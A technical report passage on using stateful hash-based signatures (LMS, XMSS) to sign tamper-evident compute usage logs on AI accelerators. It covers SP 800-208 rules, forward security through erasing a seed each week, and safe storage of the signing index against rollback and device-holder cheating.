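SP 800-208 forbids signing modules from exporting their private keys. Companies objected because a module failure can destroy a key that many devices trust. In November 2024, Moody announced that NIST would revise the document to allow export while limiting the risks, and Kelsey outlined the plan in *Stateful HBS Backups* (2024). NIST described the revision as still in progress in April 2025. It remained unfinished a year later, according to the abstract of *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026), an ICMC talk about the plans and timetable. Wiggers and colleagues still based the guidance they published in September 2026 on the 2020 version.

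Key export would have little benefit for a compute usage log. If a chip fails, its replacement can start with a new key, and the old signatures remain valid. But export would give a device holder another way to obtain two live copies of a key, so a specification for log signers should keep the ban.

### How a logging chip differs from a firmware signer

Compute logging fits NIST's three characteristics only in part. The records have to last, and a scheme built into silicon is hard to replace. But the urgency of 2020, when NIST was still developing its general-purpose post-quantum signatures, has passed. If on-chip metering takes another 18 months to 4 years to develop, as estimated in a source Ansari cites, designers have time to build in ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. Changing schemes later is also easier than for firmware, because a log's verifier runs ordinary software that can accept a new scheme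 at any time, while the code that checks firmware signatures may sit in millions of devices in the field. If the chip's signing code can be updated, new entries can use the new scheme too.

Log signing also changes the device's role from verifying signatures to producing them. Riou recommends LMS because it is fast and simple on the device, but a device that only verifies firmware needs just a hash function and a public key, and keeps no secret or state. A logging chip must protect a secret seed, supply randomizers, compute hash trees and record every used leaf index in memory that survives a power cut. A chip that verifies LMS firmware signatures could reuse its hash function, but it may have none of the rest.

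Government testing requirements are stricter for signing than for verification. The NSA expects a product that only verifies signatures to pass an algorithm test, whereas signing under SP 800-208 requires a validated hardware module. The agency does not expect the commercial products it evaluates to generate LMS or XMSS signatures. LMS verification is still well suited to protecting the metering code in compute logging, which matters because a log can't be trusted if the device holder can replace that code.

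Signing rates differ even more. Riou regards a firmware release as a rare event, and at PQShield a release can follow weeks or months of security evaluation. Riou calculates that an LMS key with 32,768 signatures would last 89 years at one release a day. The same key would last about 3.7 years for the hourly reference log and less than 23 days for the minute-by-minute one. Some software makers sign far more often than Riou assumes. Gazdag mentioned hundreds of signatures a day, and Sorce described vendors that may build hundreds of packages daily. A chip that signs every minute makes 1,440 signatures a day, which is closer to the users for whom the NSA suggests ML-DSA. Capacity alone does not rule out LMS, since a tree of height 25 allows 33.5 million signatures. But a logging chip that stops signing leaves a gap in the record, whereas a manufacturer can wait a day or two if its signing module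 breaks.

Cooper and colleagues want signing done in a highly controlled environment. A manufacturer can do this by keeping a few modules in a locked room and training the staff who use them. But an owner of 100,000 AI chips would have 100,000 signers spread across its data centres, and each would have to enforce the rules on its own. Wiggers and colleagues recommend dividing duties among staff so that an attack requires several people to collude, but this is little help if they all work for the device holder.

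A manufacturer also has a strong interest in signing correctly, because if it reuses a one-time key, an attacker may be able to sign malicious firmware for its products. Wiggers and colleagues point out that a verifier has to trust the signer not to have reused state. This requires little extra trust from customers who install firmware updates, since they already trust the manufacturer to write them. The verifier of a compute log can't rely on the device holder to avoid reuse, because the holder might gain from rolling back the chip's state. It has to trust the chip to prevent this.

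A compromised key is easier to handle in log signing than in firmware signing. A firmware key can cover an entire product line, and Riou notes that there is usually no fix if someone compromises it, because the devices cannot replace the public key. A log key covers a single chip. If it is compromised, the verifier can remove it from the list of trusted keys and distrust only that chip's entries, unless the same flaw affects every chip of that model.

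### One signature for two log entries

With the NSA's preferred 192-bit parameter set, a signer can find a collision in about 2⁹⁶ trials, compared with 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit hash. This matters only if the verifier distrusts the signer.

To make one LMS signature valid for two log entries, a signer first fixes the leaf index and the randomizer, which is part of the signature. The signer then hashes many versions of a true entry and many versions of a false one until a true version and a false version have the same digest. The versions can differ in any field that looks random to the verifier, such as a memory fingerprint. A signature on the shared digest is valid for both entries. The one-time key has signed only one digest, so this is not state reuse, and the signature reveals no additional chain values.

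A manufacturer gains nothing from finding two messages with the same hash, because it can sign bad firmware directly. A device holder who controls the signer can also sign a false entry directly, but a colliding pair lets the holder decide later which entry to show. Suppose the verifier collects only the signatures each day, to protect trade secrets, and sees the entries at an inspection. Signing a second entry with the same leaf would not help the holder, because the verifier already has the first signature. With a colliding pair, the signature the verifier has is valid for both entries.

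Even if each hash took only 1,000 operations, the search's 2⁹⁶ hashes would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 25,000 years at Shavit's speed estimate, although chips designed for hashing would be much faster. Each search also yields only one ambiguous signature, because the tree identifier and leaf index are part of the hash input. If the log is a hash chain, every later signature also depends on the entry, so the holder would need a new collision for each of them. A log with a single signature per inspection is the most exposed design, because that signature covers everything since the previous inspection.

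In November 2024, members of the mailing list discussed whether this weakness means that LMS and XMSS lack non-repudiation, meaning that signers cannot later deny what they signed. Mattsson quoted a blog post by the internet company Cloudflare that described non-repudiation as the weak point. The LMS variant in the post had 192 bits of security against forgery, but only 96 bits against a signer who makes one signature for two messages. Mattsson tended to agree instead with Cooper and colleagues, who argue that the schemes' formal security is intact because only the signer could have made the signature. On this view, signers remain responsible for every signature, and the schemes lack only "some exotic message commitment property". Mattsson asked NIST to clarify the point in its revision. Rune Fiedler replied that researchers call the missing property "message-bound" or "non-colliding" signatures,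 and that a 2002 paper had used "non-repudiation" for the absence of signatures that fit two messages.

The two sides mostly disagree about what the word means. Mattsson's definition is enough for firmware, where the customer wants to know who signed. The verifier of a compute log also needs to know which entry the chip signed, so the property Mattsson calls exotic is a basic requirement for logs.

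A log signer should therefore use a 256-bit hash and accept longer signatures, even though the NSA prefers the 192-bit version. If a chip supports only the 192-bit version, the verifier can collect the log's 256-bit chain digest with each signature. To change an entry later, the holder would then need to find two histories with the same chain digest, which again takes about 2¹²⁸ trials.

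## Forward security and whether LMS and XMSS provide it

Forward security limits the damage when someone steals a chip's private key. In a forward-secure scheme, a thief who has today's key cannot forge signatures for earlier periods.

The NIST-approved forms of LMS and XMSS are not forward secure, though cryptographers often describe hash-based signatures as inherently so. A chip can regain most of this property by splitting its key into many trees and erasing each tree's seed after use.

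### What forward security means

Ross Anderson suggested forward security in 1997, and *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) formally defined it. The scheme in that paper relies on the difficulty of factoring, so a quantum computer would break it, but the definition applies to any signature scheme. The name is a little confusing because the property protects past signatures.

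A forward-secure scheme divides the life of a key pair into T periods. The public key pk stays the same throughout, while the private key changes from one period to the next. The scheme consists of four algorithms:

- Key generation produces pk and the first private key, sk₀.
- Update turns skᵢ into skᵢ₊₁, after which the signer erases skᵢ.
- Signing uses skᵢ, and the signature carries the period number i.
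- Verification uses pk and checks that the signature is valid for that message in period i.

The definition of security takes the form of a game between an attacker and an honest signer.

1. The signer generates the keys and gives pk to the attacker.
2. In each period, the attacker may ask for signatures on messages of their choice.
3. In some period t, which the attacker chooses, they break in and receive skₜ.
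4. The attacker produces a message, a signature and a period number t\*. They win if the signature is valid for period t\*, t\* is earlier than t, and the signer never signed that message in period t\*.

The scheme is forward secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. t\* must be earlier than t because anyone who has skₜ can sign for period t and, by running the update, for every later one. In the 2011 paper that introduced XMSS, Huelsing and colleagues use the same definition and end each period after one signature, so the attacker gets at most one signature per period. A period can also be a day or a week.

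Signers may leak their own keys to repudiate documents they signed earlier, as *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (Malkin, Micciancio and Miner, 2002) mentions. A device holder could try this with a truthful log that has become inconvenient, by publishing the chip's key in year eight and arguing that anybody could have written the entries for year two. With forward security, that argument fails unless the holder can make a case that the key leaked in year two.

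### Why hash-based schemes seem to have it

Hülsing (2013), in *XMSS Practical Hash-Based Signatures*, a set of slides by the lead author of the XMSS specification, lists "inherently forward secure" among the advantages of hash-based schemes. The reasoning behind this, applied to a log, goes as follows:

1. Each entry has its own one-time key.
2. The chip can erase a one-time key as soon as it has signed the entry.
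3. The secrets that remain in the chip do not reveal the keys it has erased.
4. A thief therefore cannot sign anything with a used key, and the old entries are safe.

The argument is sound if the chip picks every one-time key at random and independently of the others, because someone who steals the unused keys then learns nothing about the used ones. But storing these keys would take 188 megabytes of secret memory even for the hourly reference log. In practice, chips would store a seed and compute the keys from it, so whether the argument holds depends on how they compute them.

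Suhail, Hussain and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Hash-based Signatures in Quantum-Safe Internet of Things*, explain that a signer can derive successive seeds and one-time keys from an initial seed. They say this method saves memory and provides forward security, which they call forward secrecy. However, they describe the initial seed as the private key and do not mention erasing it. If the signer keeps the initial seed, a thief who steals it can derive every later seed and key, including those already used.

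### Why a single seed breaks the argument

NIST requires the signer to compute all of a tree's one-time keys from one seed, and every other input to the computation is public. Anyone who obtains the remaining secret can therefore compute the used keys, which contradicts the third step of the argument.

In terms of the formal definition, the private key in period i is the pair (SEED, i), and the update turns it into (SEED, i + 1). An attacker who breaks in and receives (SEED, t) can recover any earlier key by replacing t with a smaller number, and so always wins the game.

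Suppose a chip starts an hourly log at midnight on 1 January 2027, using leaf 0. It signs the entry for midnight on 1 March 2028 with leaf 10,200. In June 2034, when the chip has reached leaf 65,000, someone extracts the seed. To replace the entry from 2028, the thief proceeds as follows:

1. They compute the 67 chain secrets for leaf 10,200, which takes 67 hash calls.
2. They write a false entry, choose a randomizer and compute the digest.
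3. They hash each secret as many times as the digest and checksum require, about 500 hash calls in total.
4. They copy the authentication path from the genuine signature, because the path depends only on the leaf.

The false entry changes the log's hash chain, so the thief must also re-sign the 54,800 later entries. At roughly 600 hash calls per entry, this takes about 33 million calls, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. A verifier who kept the genuine signatures would notice the conflict, but one who first sees the log in 2034 would not.

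Advancing the counter does not provide forward security, because the counter only records which leaf an honest signer should use next. Advancing it erases no key material, and a thief can ignore it. Wiggers and colleagues also distinguish the private key, which is a static, long-lived secret, from the state, which changes with each signature. A scheme whose secret never changes cannot be forward secure. As an alternative, they mention puncturable signature schemes, where the key itself can lose the ability to sign certain messages and may be inseparable from the state. Those schemes are still at the research stage, and nobody has standardised or deployed them.

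### The forward-secure generator in the 2011 paper

The designers of XMSS knew about this problem. Their 2011 paper, *XMSS – A Practical Forward Secure Signature Scheme based on Minimal Security Assumptions*, describes two versions of the scheme. The basic version computes all one-time keys from a single seed, and the paper claims only ordinary unforgeability for it. The second version, which the paper calls forward secure, replaces the fixed seed with a chain of seeds, following an idea of Hugo Krawczyk's.

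The chain comes from a forward-secure generator, FsGen. It takes the current state, here meaning the generator's secret value and not the counter of used keys, and produces a new state and an output:

FsGen(Stateᵢ₋₁) = (Stateᵢ, Outᵢ), with Stateᵢ = f(Stateᵢ₋₁, 0) and Outᵢ = f(Stateᵢ₋₁, 1).

Here f is a pseudorandom function with the old state as its key, so nobody who lacks the key can tell its outputs from random strings. It could be built by applying SHA-256 to the old state followed by a 0 or a 1. The signer expands Outᵢ into the chain secrets of a single one-time key.

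```
State0 ----> State1 ----> State2 ----> State3 ----> ...
   |            |            |            |
   v            v            v            v
 Out1         Out2         Out3         Out4
   |            |            |            |
 leaf 0       leaf 1       leaf 2       leaf 3
```

The signer erases the old state after each step and the output after signing. A thief who finds State₂ in the chip can compute everything to its right, but can't get back to State₁ without inverting f. In the example above, the thief of June 2034 would have to invert f more than 54,000 times to recover the state used for the entry they want to change.

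FsGen makes authentication paths harder to compute. The usual algorithm computes some one-time public keys long before their turn, so that the nodes are ready when the signer needs them. The signer can derive any leaf directly from a fixed seed, but with FsGen it has to compute every state up to that leaf in order. Huelsing and colleagues therefore store 2H states from different points along the chain, where H is the height of the tree. For a tree of height 20 and a 256-bit hash, this is 40 states or 1,280 bytes, compared with less than 64 bytes for the basic version. The extra states all come after the current one, so they do not expose earlier keys.

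The security proof converts any attacker who can forge old signatures into a test that distinguishes FsGen's outputs from random strings. The test guesses in advance which of the 2ᴴ periods the attacker will break in during, and stops if the guess is wrong. This weakens the provable bound by a factor of 2ᴴ, and the proof for the generator itself adds another factor of up to 2ᴴ⁺¹. With H = 20, the two factors together remove 41 bits, leaving about 215 of the original 256. Other parts of the same proof already limit the bound to about 196 bits for base-16 digits, according to the paper's formula for classical generic attacks, so adding forward security reduces the provable strength by almost nothing.

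### What the specifications permit

RFC 8391, the XMSS specification, lets the implementer choose how to generate the private keys. It allows independent random keys or any pseudorandom method that is as strong as the rest of the scheme, and the 2011 generator qualifies. According to the RFC, the choice does not affect interoperability, because signatures look the same and any standard verifier accepts them. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the log's signatures whether the chip uses a forward-secure generator, and has to examine the chip's design or rely on someone who has.

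The RFC's example for multi-tree keys is not forward secure, because it derives the separate seed for each tree from one master seed. Erasing a finished tree's seed does not protect that tree's key while the master seed is still in the chip, since a thief who extracts the master seed can compute the erased seed again.

SP 800-208 doesn't allow a choice within a tree, because its single-seed rule applies to both LMS and XMSS. A chip that uses the 2011 generator inside a tree can therefore comply with RFC 8391 but not with SP 800-208.

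There may be a way around this for small trees. The rules prescribe how to generate the one-time keys but not how to store them. Cooper and colleagues' pseudocode for XMSS key generation produces a private key that contains all the one-time keys but not the secret seed. A chip could likewise store the one-time keys, erase the seed once it has built the tree, and then erase each one-time key after use. This appears to comply, although a testing laboratory might read the rules differently. It would also again require 2,144 bytes of memory per leaf.

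SP 800-208 requires a separate random seed for each tree, which rules out the master seed in RFC 8391's example. This stricter rule helps forward security between trees, because once a chip erases the seed of a finished tree, nothing else in the chip can regenerate it.

### Erasing one seed a week

A chip can use this rule to make its log forward secure with a period of one week. The design below is inferred from the standards and has not been published or tested, but it uses only parts that SP 800-208 approves.

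The chip's upper LMS tree has height 10, which gives it enough leaves (1,024) to sign one lower tree for each of the 522 weeks in ten years, counting the last incomplete one. A log with a signature every minute needs 10,080 signatures a week, so each lower tree has height 15, the smallest permitted height that suffices, with 32,768 leaves. During week k, the chip signs entries with lower tree k. When the week ends, it erases that tree's seed, and any unused leaves are lost with it.

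XMSS^MT is less flexible than HSS here. Its approved parameter sets have trees of height 5, 10 or 20, and none of these fits a week of minute-by-minute signatures well. The hourly log needs only 168 signatures a week, so an XMSS^MT key with two levels of height 10 would be enough.

Erasing the weekly seeds is not enough if the chip runs its multi-tree key in the usual way. It would then create each lower tree when the week begins and sign its root with the upper tree, which means keeping the upper tree's seed for ten years. A thief who arrives in week 300 finds that seed. They cannot recover the erased seed for week 60, but they do not need it:

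1. They generate a new lower tree with a seed of their own.
2. They compute the one-time key for leaf 60 of the upper tree from the upper seed.
3. They sign the new tree's root with that key.
4. They sign false entries for week 60 with the new tree.

The resulting signatures verify against the chip's genuine public key. That key is the root of the upper tree, which depends on the upper tree's one-time keys but not on the lower trees' roots that those keys sign, so it does not tie week 60 to the original lower tree.

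To prevent this, the chip can create all 522 lower trees before it starts logging, sign their roots with the upper tree, and then erase the upper seed. After that, nobody, including the chip, can sign another root. The chip keeps the 522 weekly seeds, which take up less than 17 kilobytes, and erases them one by one. The 522 signatures on the roots are public and can be stored anywhere, although the verifier should keep a copy in case the device holder loses them. The main drawback is that setup takes about 17 billion hash calls.

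Cooper and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for a different reason. If the hardware module holding the upper key fails, nobody can add lower trees, so they advise generating all lower trees in the initial key ceremony. The upper key is "no longer needed" once it has signed them. They also require the signer to sign each root only once and allow it to store the resulting signature outside the module, both of which fit this design. The design is essentially Anderson's original construction, in which a master key certifies a separate key for each period and the signer then destroys the master key. Libert, Quisquater and Yung (2007), in *Forward-Secure Signatures in Untrusted Update Environments*, say Anderson's version needs a lot of storage, but an AI chip can easily store 522 seeds.

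The table compares what a thief would find in the chip during week 300, counting from week 0.

| Key design | Secrets in the chip | Earliest entry the thief can forge |
|---|---|---|
| One tree with one seed | The seed | First entry of the log |
| Weekly trees with a shared master seed | The master seed | First entry of the log |
| Weekly trees, upper seed still in the chip | Upper seed and the current weekly seed | First entry of the log |
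| Weekly trees, all signed at the start, upper seed erased | Seeds for weeks 300 to 521 | First entry of week 300 |
| One tree with the 2011 generator | Current and later states | The current entry |

Designers could leave out the upper tree and give the verifier a list of the 522 weekly public keys, which for LMS comes to about 29 kilobytes per chip. This requires only single-tree LMS and leaves no upper seed to steal. Cooper and colleagues mention using multiple public keys in this way as an option for surviving the loss of a module. Alternatively, the chip could store the upper tree's 522 one-time keys individually, which would take about 1.1 megabytes, and erase each key after it signs its weekly root. The chip could then create the lower trees as needed.

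A third possibility is to keep the upper key in a regulator's hardware module and have the chip submit each new root for signing. Someone who breaks into the chip then can't reach the upper key. But the regulator could rewrite the log, and device holders may not accept that. The chip would also need a connection every week.

A shorter period leaves less of the log exposed if someone steals the key. For the hourly log, a lower tree of height 5 has 32 leaves, enough for a day. The chip would need 3,653 such trees and an upper tree of height 15.

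### What the verifier has to check

Forward security is defined in terms of period numbers, not dates. A thief who takes the seeds for weeks 300 to 521 can use tree 300 to sign an entry dated 1 March 2028. The definition does not count this as a forgery for an earlier period, because the signature carries the number 300. The verifier has to reject it by comparing the entry's date with the tree number. If the log started on 1 January 2027, an entry for 1 March 2028 belongs to tree 60, so the verifier should accept only a signature from that tree.

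The verifier must also require a signature from the entry's own week, even though the latest signature in a signed hash chain covers everything before it. Someone who steals the key for week 300 can change an entry from week 60, recompute the chain and produce a valid signature over the altered history. The thief cannot produce matching signatures for weeks 60 to 299, but the verifier will discover that they are missing only by asking for them. A log that keeps only its latest signature to save space therefore loses the benefit of forward security.

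### What remains unprotected

Forward security does not protect entries made after the key is stolen. With weekly trees, the thief can also rewrite entries made earlier that week. If nobody notices the theft, the chip's later entries look as trustworthy as before.

Forward security is seriously limited when the device holder is the likely thief. It works best against someone who gets access late, but the holder has the chip from the beginning and could extract all 522 weekly seeds in the first week, then sign whatever log they like for ten years. Forward security still helps if the holder decides to cheat only after an incriminating training run, if a new side-channel attack makes extraction possible in year eight, or if the chip changes hands.

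Forward security also makes physical inspections more valuable. Suppose an inspector examines a chip in year five and finds no sign of tampering. If Shavit is right that most hardware attacks leave lasting damage, the inspector can be fairly confident that nobody had extracted the seeds by then. With forward security, the entries from the first five years remain credible even if someone steals the key in year six. With a single seed, that theft would discredit them too, unless the inspector had copied the latest digest. At Shavit's sampling rate, though, inspectors would never examine most chips.

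Forward security also does not prevent deletion. A thief or device holder who cannot alter the entries for week 60 can still destroy them. The verifier will see that the week is missing, because tree 60 has a valid root and no entries, but cannot recover what the chip recorded. Forward security also does not help if someone breaks the hash function, since that person could forge old signatures from public information alone.

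Finally, forward security depends on the chip fully erasing each weekly seed before anyone copies it. An attacker who obtains a surviving copy can forge that week's entries. Flash memory often writes new data to a fresh location and leaves the old data in place for a while, and restoring a snapshot can bring back an erased seed.

An attacker can also delay the erasure. Libert and colleagues warn that someone who controls the signer's computer may hold back its clock and so obtain a key that the signer should already have erased. A device holder who can influence the chip's clock could keep it in week 60 for as long as the extraction takes. Libert and colleagues study schemes that encrypt the evolving key with a second secret, such as one derived from a password, which the signer supplies only when signing. This would add little for a chip that signs every minute without supervision, because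 the chip would have to store both secrets. Erasing the seed after a week by the clock or after 10,080 signatures, whichever comes first, would help more. The holder could then delay the erasure only by stopping the log, which leaves a gap.

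## Storing, updating and backing up the key state

An LMS or XMSS signer stores a seed and a leaf index, which need different kinds of protection. The seed is secret and usually stays the same for the life of the tree. The index is public, because every signature contains it, but it must increase with each signature. If it ever falls, the chip signs two log entries with the same one-time key, and anyone who sees both signatures may be able to forge more.

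The index takes 4 bytes for a single XMSS tree and 8 bytes for a multi-tree key, according to *State Management for Hash-Based Signatures* (McGrew, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2016). Signers usually also store some tree nodes so that they can compute the next authentication path quickly. One common algorithm needs up to 1,664 bytes of nodes for a tree of height 16. Losing these nodes only causes a delay, because the chip can recompute them from the seed, but losing an index update can expose the key.

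In two designs from the previous section, the secret key material changes over time instead of staying static. The 2011 forward-secure generator replaces its secret after every signature, so the state grows to 36 bytes, which hold the index and the next seed. A chip with weekly trees erases one seed a week. In both cases, the chip has to update its secrets as reliably as its index.

### Updating the index before releasing the signature

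The central rule is that the chip must advance the index in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, before the signature leaves the signer. Cooper and colleagues also forbid the signer to accept another request until it has stored the new index. A safe sequence looks like this:

1. The chip reads the index i from non-volatile memory.
2. It writes i + 1 to that memory.
3. It reads the value back from the memory itself and checks it.
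4. It signs the entry with leaf i.
5. It releases the signature.

If the power fails between steps 3 and 5, the chip restarts with i + 1 and never uses leaf i. This wastes one key and does no other harm.

A cache can break the rule even when the firmware performs the steps in the right order. A cache is fast temporary memory that holds data on its way to slower storage, and it usually loses its contents when the power fails. Suppose the stored index is 5,000 and the chip skips the check in step 3:

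1. At 14:07, the firmware issues a write of 5,001. The value goes into a cache, and the storage system reports that the write is complete.
2. The chip signs the 14:07 entry with leaf 5,000 and releases the signature.
3. The power fails before the cache passes the new value to the flash memory.
4. The chip restarts at 14:12 and reads the old index, 5,000.
5. It signs the 14:12 entry with leaf 5,000.

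The log now contains two signatures made with the same one-time key. Nobody attacked the chip, and a programmer reading the firmware might find nothing wrong with it.

An ordinary computer may have several caches, and McGrew and colleagues describe one in the operating system and another inside the disk. A program can tell the operating system to write data through immediately, but the disk may need a separate command to empty its cache. They consider reading the data back the secure way to confirm a write, provided the data doesn't come from a cache. Storing the state adds several milliseconds to each signature, which could slow down a busy server but hardly matters for a chip that signs once a minute.

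### Atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability

In RFC 10033, published in September 2026, Wiggers and colleagues recommend that a state management system have the four properties that database engineers call ACID. These apply to a logging chip as follows.

- Atomicity means that an update either happens completely or not at all. Suppose the chip overwrites a four-byte index one byte at a time, starting with the lowest byte. Going from 65,535 to 65,536 changes 00 00 FF FF to 00 01 00 00 in hexadecimal. If the power fails after two bytes, the memory holds 00 00 00 00, and the chip starts again at leaf 0. To avoid this, the chip can write each new index to a fresh location with a checksum and use the highest valid value when it restarts.
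- Consistency means that the stored index is always a valid successor to the previous one. If two copies of it disagree, the chip must not accept the lower one.
- Isolation means that simultaneous operations cannot interfere. If an inspector requests a signature just as the scheduled entry is due, both operations could read index 5,000. The signer has to finish one before it starts the other.
- Durability means that a completed update survives a crash or a power failure. The cached write at 14:07 lacked this property.

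These properties are hard to guarantee in software on a general-purpose machine. When a program splits into two processes, or an administrator copies a virtual machine, both copies start from the same index. Wiggers and colleagues therefore recommend dedicated cryptographic hardware, partly because it can include a counter that resists rollback.

Some modules have a monotonic counter, which can only increase. In the type that Cooper and colleagues describe, the value increases every time the module reads it, so there is no separate write that the firmware could skip or a cache could delay. The signer uses each reading as its leaf index, and the next reading is higher even if the power fails straight afterwards. The index must always match the counter, so a signer that copies the counter into ordinary memory and continues from the copy loses this protection.

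### What SP 800-208 would require of an AI chip

The module rules in SP 800-208 apply to US federal agencies, but a regulator or treaty body could adopt them for log signers too. The rules were written for devices such as hardware security modules. They would have the following consequences for a signer built into an AI accelerator.

| Rule from Cooper and colleagues | Consequence for an accelerator |
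|---|---|
| Signing only in a validated hardware module | Software on the host server cannot be the signer |
| Level 3 physical security or higher | The signer needs a package that meets the second-highest of four levels |
| An operating environment that users cannot freely modify | The device holder must not be able to load its own code into the signer |
| Key generation and a source of randomness inside the module | The signer needs its own random number generator and must compute its own trees |
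| No export of private keys, even in encrypted form | If the chip fails, its key is lost |
| No mode that bypasses the approved functions | The manufacturer cannot leave a debugging mode that skips the index update |

The separate "guarantee processor" that Petrie and Aarne propose could meet these rules more easily than a signing routine on the accelerator's management processor. Its designers could draw the module's boundary around a small processor, its memory and its random number generator, leaving out the much larger AI chip. A testing laboratory validates a module's design, so one validation could cover every chip of that model.

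Generating the key on the chip takes about 34 billion hash calls for a single LMS tree of height 25 with base-16 digits. The factory cannot compute the tree on a fast server and copy it to the chip, because no compliant module may export the seed.

The non-volatile memory may be a bigger problem. The most advanced manufacturing processes generally don't offer flash memory on the same piece of silicon as the logic, so the index would have to go into a separate memory chip or into fuses, one-bit cells that the chip can set once and never clear. A separate memory chip would need to be inside the protected package, since a device holder who can reach it could copy its contents and restore them later.

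Even if the signer met Level 3, it might not withstand a device holder who has years to attack it and spare chips to practise on.

### Reserving indexes in blocks

McGrew and colleagues propose a way to write to non-volatile memory less often. Instead of storing each new index, the signer reserves a block of u indexes with a single write and then uses them from volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. With blocks of 1,000, it works like this:

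1. The stored index is 5,000. The chip writes 6,000 and checks the write.
2. It signs with leaves 5,000 to 5,999 and keeps its place in volatile memory.
3. When the block runs out, it writes 7,000 and continues.
4. If the power fails at leaf 5,300, the chip restarts from the stored value, 6,000, and never uses the rest of the old block.

The minute-by-minute reference log would then need about 5,300 counter writes in ten years, not 5.26 million. One power loss a day would waste at most 3,653 × 1,000, or about 3.65 million, keys, bringing the total used, including signatures, to about 8.9 million. An LMS tree of height 25 has 33.5 million leaves, which is enough even with seven power losses a day. The log would need this tree even without reservation, because the next smaller one that NIST allows has only about a million leaves. Where a taller tree is necessary, Wiggers and colleagues estimate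 that it makes signatures 2% to 12% longer.

The same block size works poorly for the hourly log. If the chip lost power every day, it would discard 976 of every 1,000 keys and use up 3.65 million keys to make 87,700 signatures. It can store every index instead, because that takes only 87,700 writes.

With weekly trees, the block size should also divide the number of leaves in a bottom tree, as McGrew and colleagues advise. A tree with 32,768 leaves contains 32 blocks of 1,024. Signing every minute for a week uses 10 blocks, and a power loss every day uses at most 7 more. But a device holder could use up all 32 blocks by restarting the chip 32 times on a Monday morning. The chip would then be unable to sign until the following Monday, and the holder could blame the gap in signatures on faulty power. With blocks of 64, the holder would need 512 restarts, which would be much harder to explain.

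Reserving indices in blocks also makes missing signatures harder to detect, which matters for logs but not for firmware. If the chip stores every index, a power loss skips at most one leaf, so a verifier who sees leaf 5,099 followed by leaf 5,900 can tell that 800 signatures are probably missing. If the chip reserves blocks of 1,000, a jump from 5,099 to 6,000 looks like an ordinary power loss.

A device holder could exploit this if the chip also keeps the latest digest of the hash chain only in volatile memory. The holder could delete the last 900 entries, cut the power, and give the restarted chip an older entry to continue from. The chip can check its own signature on that entry but cannot detect whether it was the latest one. At Shavit's speed estimate, a holder who did this with 1,000 minutes of records on 100,000 chips could hide 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the EU's threshold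 of 10²⁵. The log would show the chips as switched off for almost 17 hours.

A log signer should therefore store the index and the latest digest together after every entry, before it releases the signature. A 4,096-byte flash sector holds 113 of these 36-byte records before the chip has to erase it, so ten years of entries at one a minute need about 46,500 erasures. If the records are spread over 16 sectors, each sector is erased roughly 2,900 times, and manufacturers commonly rate firmware flash for 100,000 erasures. At this signing rate, flash wear is not a good reason to reserve large blocks of indices.

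Blocks are still useful for a counter made of fuses. Setting one fuse per signature would take 5.26 million fuses, but setting one per block of 1,000 signatures takes about 5,300. The chip could keep the exact index and digest in flash and use the fuses to record which block it has reached. A flash record from an earlier block would then conflict with the fuses.

### Keeping the working keys only in volatile memory

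With a multi-tree key, the signer can reserve leaves one lower tree at a time. McGrew and colleagues suggest storing only the upper tree in non-volatile memory and keeping the seed of the current lower tree in volatile memory. A power loss destroys that seed, so the chip cannot reuse any of that tree's leaves. After restarting, the chip creates a new lower tree and signs its root with the next leaf of the upper tree. The chip updates the non-volatile index only when it starts a new lower tree.

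A lower tree of height 10 lasts 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. Ten years of signatures would fill 5,137 of these trees, and a power loss every day would require at most 3,653 more. An upper tree of height 15 has 32,768 leaves, more than enough for the total of 8,790 lower trees. McGrew and colleagues suggest that 2¹⁶ upper leaves may be enough for a system that restarts every hour. At that rate the leaves would last only about seven years, so a ten-year log would need a taller upper tree.

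This arrangement conflicts with forward security because the upper seed has to stay in the chip to sign new trees. McGrew and colleagues allow the signer to prepare lower trees in advance and store their secrets, provided it erases each secret from non-volatile storage before using it. As in the weekly design, the chip could therefore avoid the conflict by creating all 8,790 lower trees at the start and erasing the upper seed. It would then load one lower seed at a time into volatile memory. However, restarts would determine which tree signs which entry, so the verifier could no longer check that an entry for week 60 came from tree 60.

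### Spreading keys over several trees or devices

Wiggers and colleagues discuss several other ways to manage state, mostly for organisations that want one public key to survive the failure of a signing device. A fleet of logging chips has different needs, because each chip can have its own key and the verifier can add new public keys to its software at any time.

Using several public keys is the simplest option. Two LMS public keys for each of 100,000 chips take up only about 11 megabytes. A spare key in the same chip doesn't help if the chip fails, but it lets the chip continue signing if its stored index becomes unreadable. The verifier should accept the spare key only after closing the first one. Otherwise the device holder could try to keep two logs at once.

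In a distributed multi-tree key, one module holds the upper tree and other modules hold the lower ones. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, an organisation that needs 10,000 signatures creates ten lower trees of 1,024 leaves in each of two modules, so that either module can supply all the signatures if the other fails. For a chip fleet, a regulator could hold the upper tree and use it to sign one tree in each chip, so that a single public key would cover the whole fleet. But each log signature would contain a second one-time signature, and anyone who tricked the regulator's module into signing a false root could create a fictitious chip. A list of individual keys for 100,000 chips takes less than 6 megabytes, so it is the better choice unless the verifier has very little storage.

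A single tree of height h can be split into 2^(h−s) smaller trees of height s, called sectors, each with its own seed. The sector roots are ordinary nodes of the large tree, so they don't need to be signed. Each sector stores the path from its root to the top because it can't compute the other sectors' nodes. This would be impractical across a fleet because the public key depends on every sector, so a chip bought later could not join.

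Inside one chip, though, sectors would suit weekly key erasure well. A tree of height 25 could provide 1,024 weekly sectors of height 15, and each signature would contain only one one-time signature. The chip could erase each sector's seed at the end of its week, and there would be no upper seed to steal. But SP 800-208 requires a single seed for all the keys in an LMS tree, so this design doesn't appear to comply. Allowing separate sector seeds in NIST's planned revision would help log signers more than key export would.

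Devices can also share one tree by reserving separate intervals of indexes. In a discussion that Moody started on NIST's mailing list, Sorce recommended giving each signing module a small range at a time, so that it can work offline and wastes few indexes if it fails. This makes sense for a few modules that sign the same product. Logging chips would need coordination that separate keys avoid, and if two chips received the same range by mistake, they would compromise the key for the whole group.

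### Moving or replacing a key

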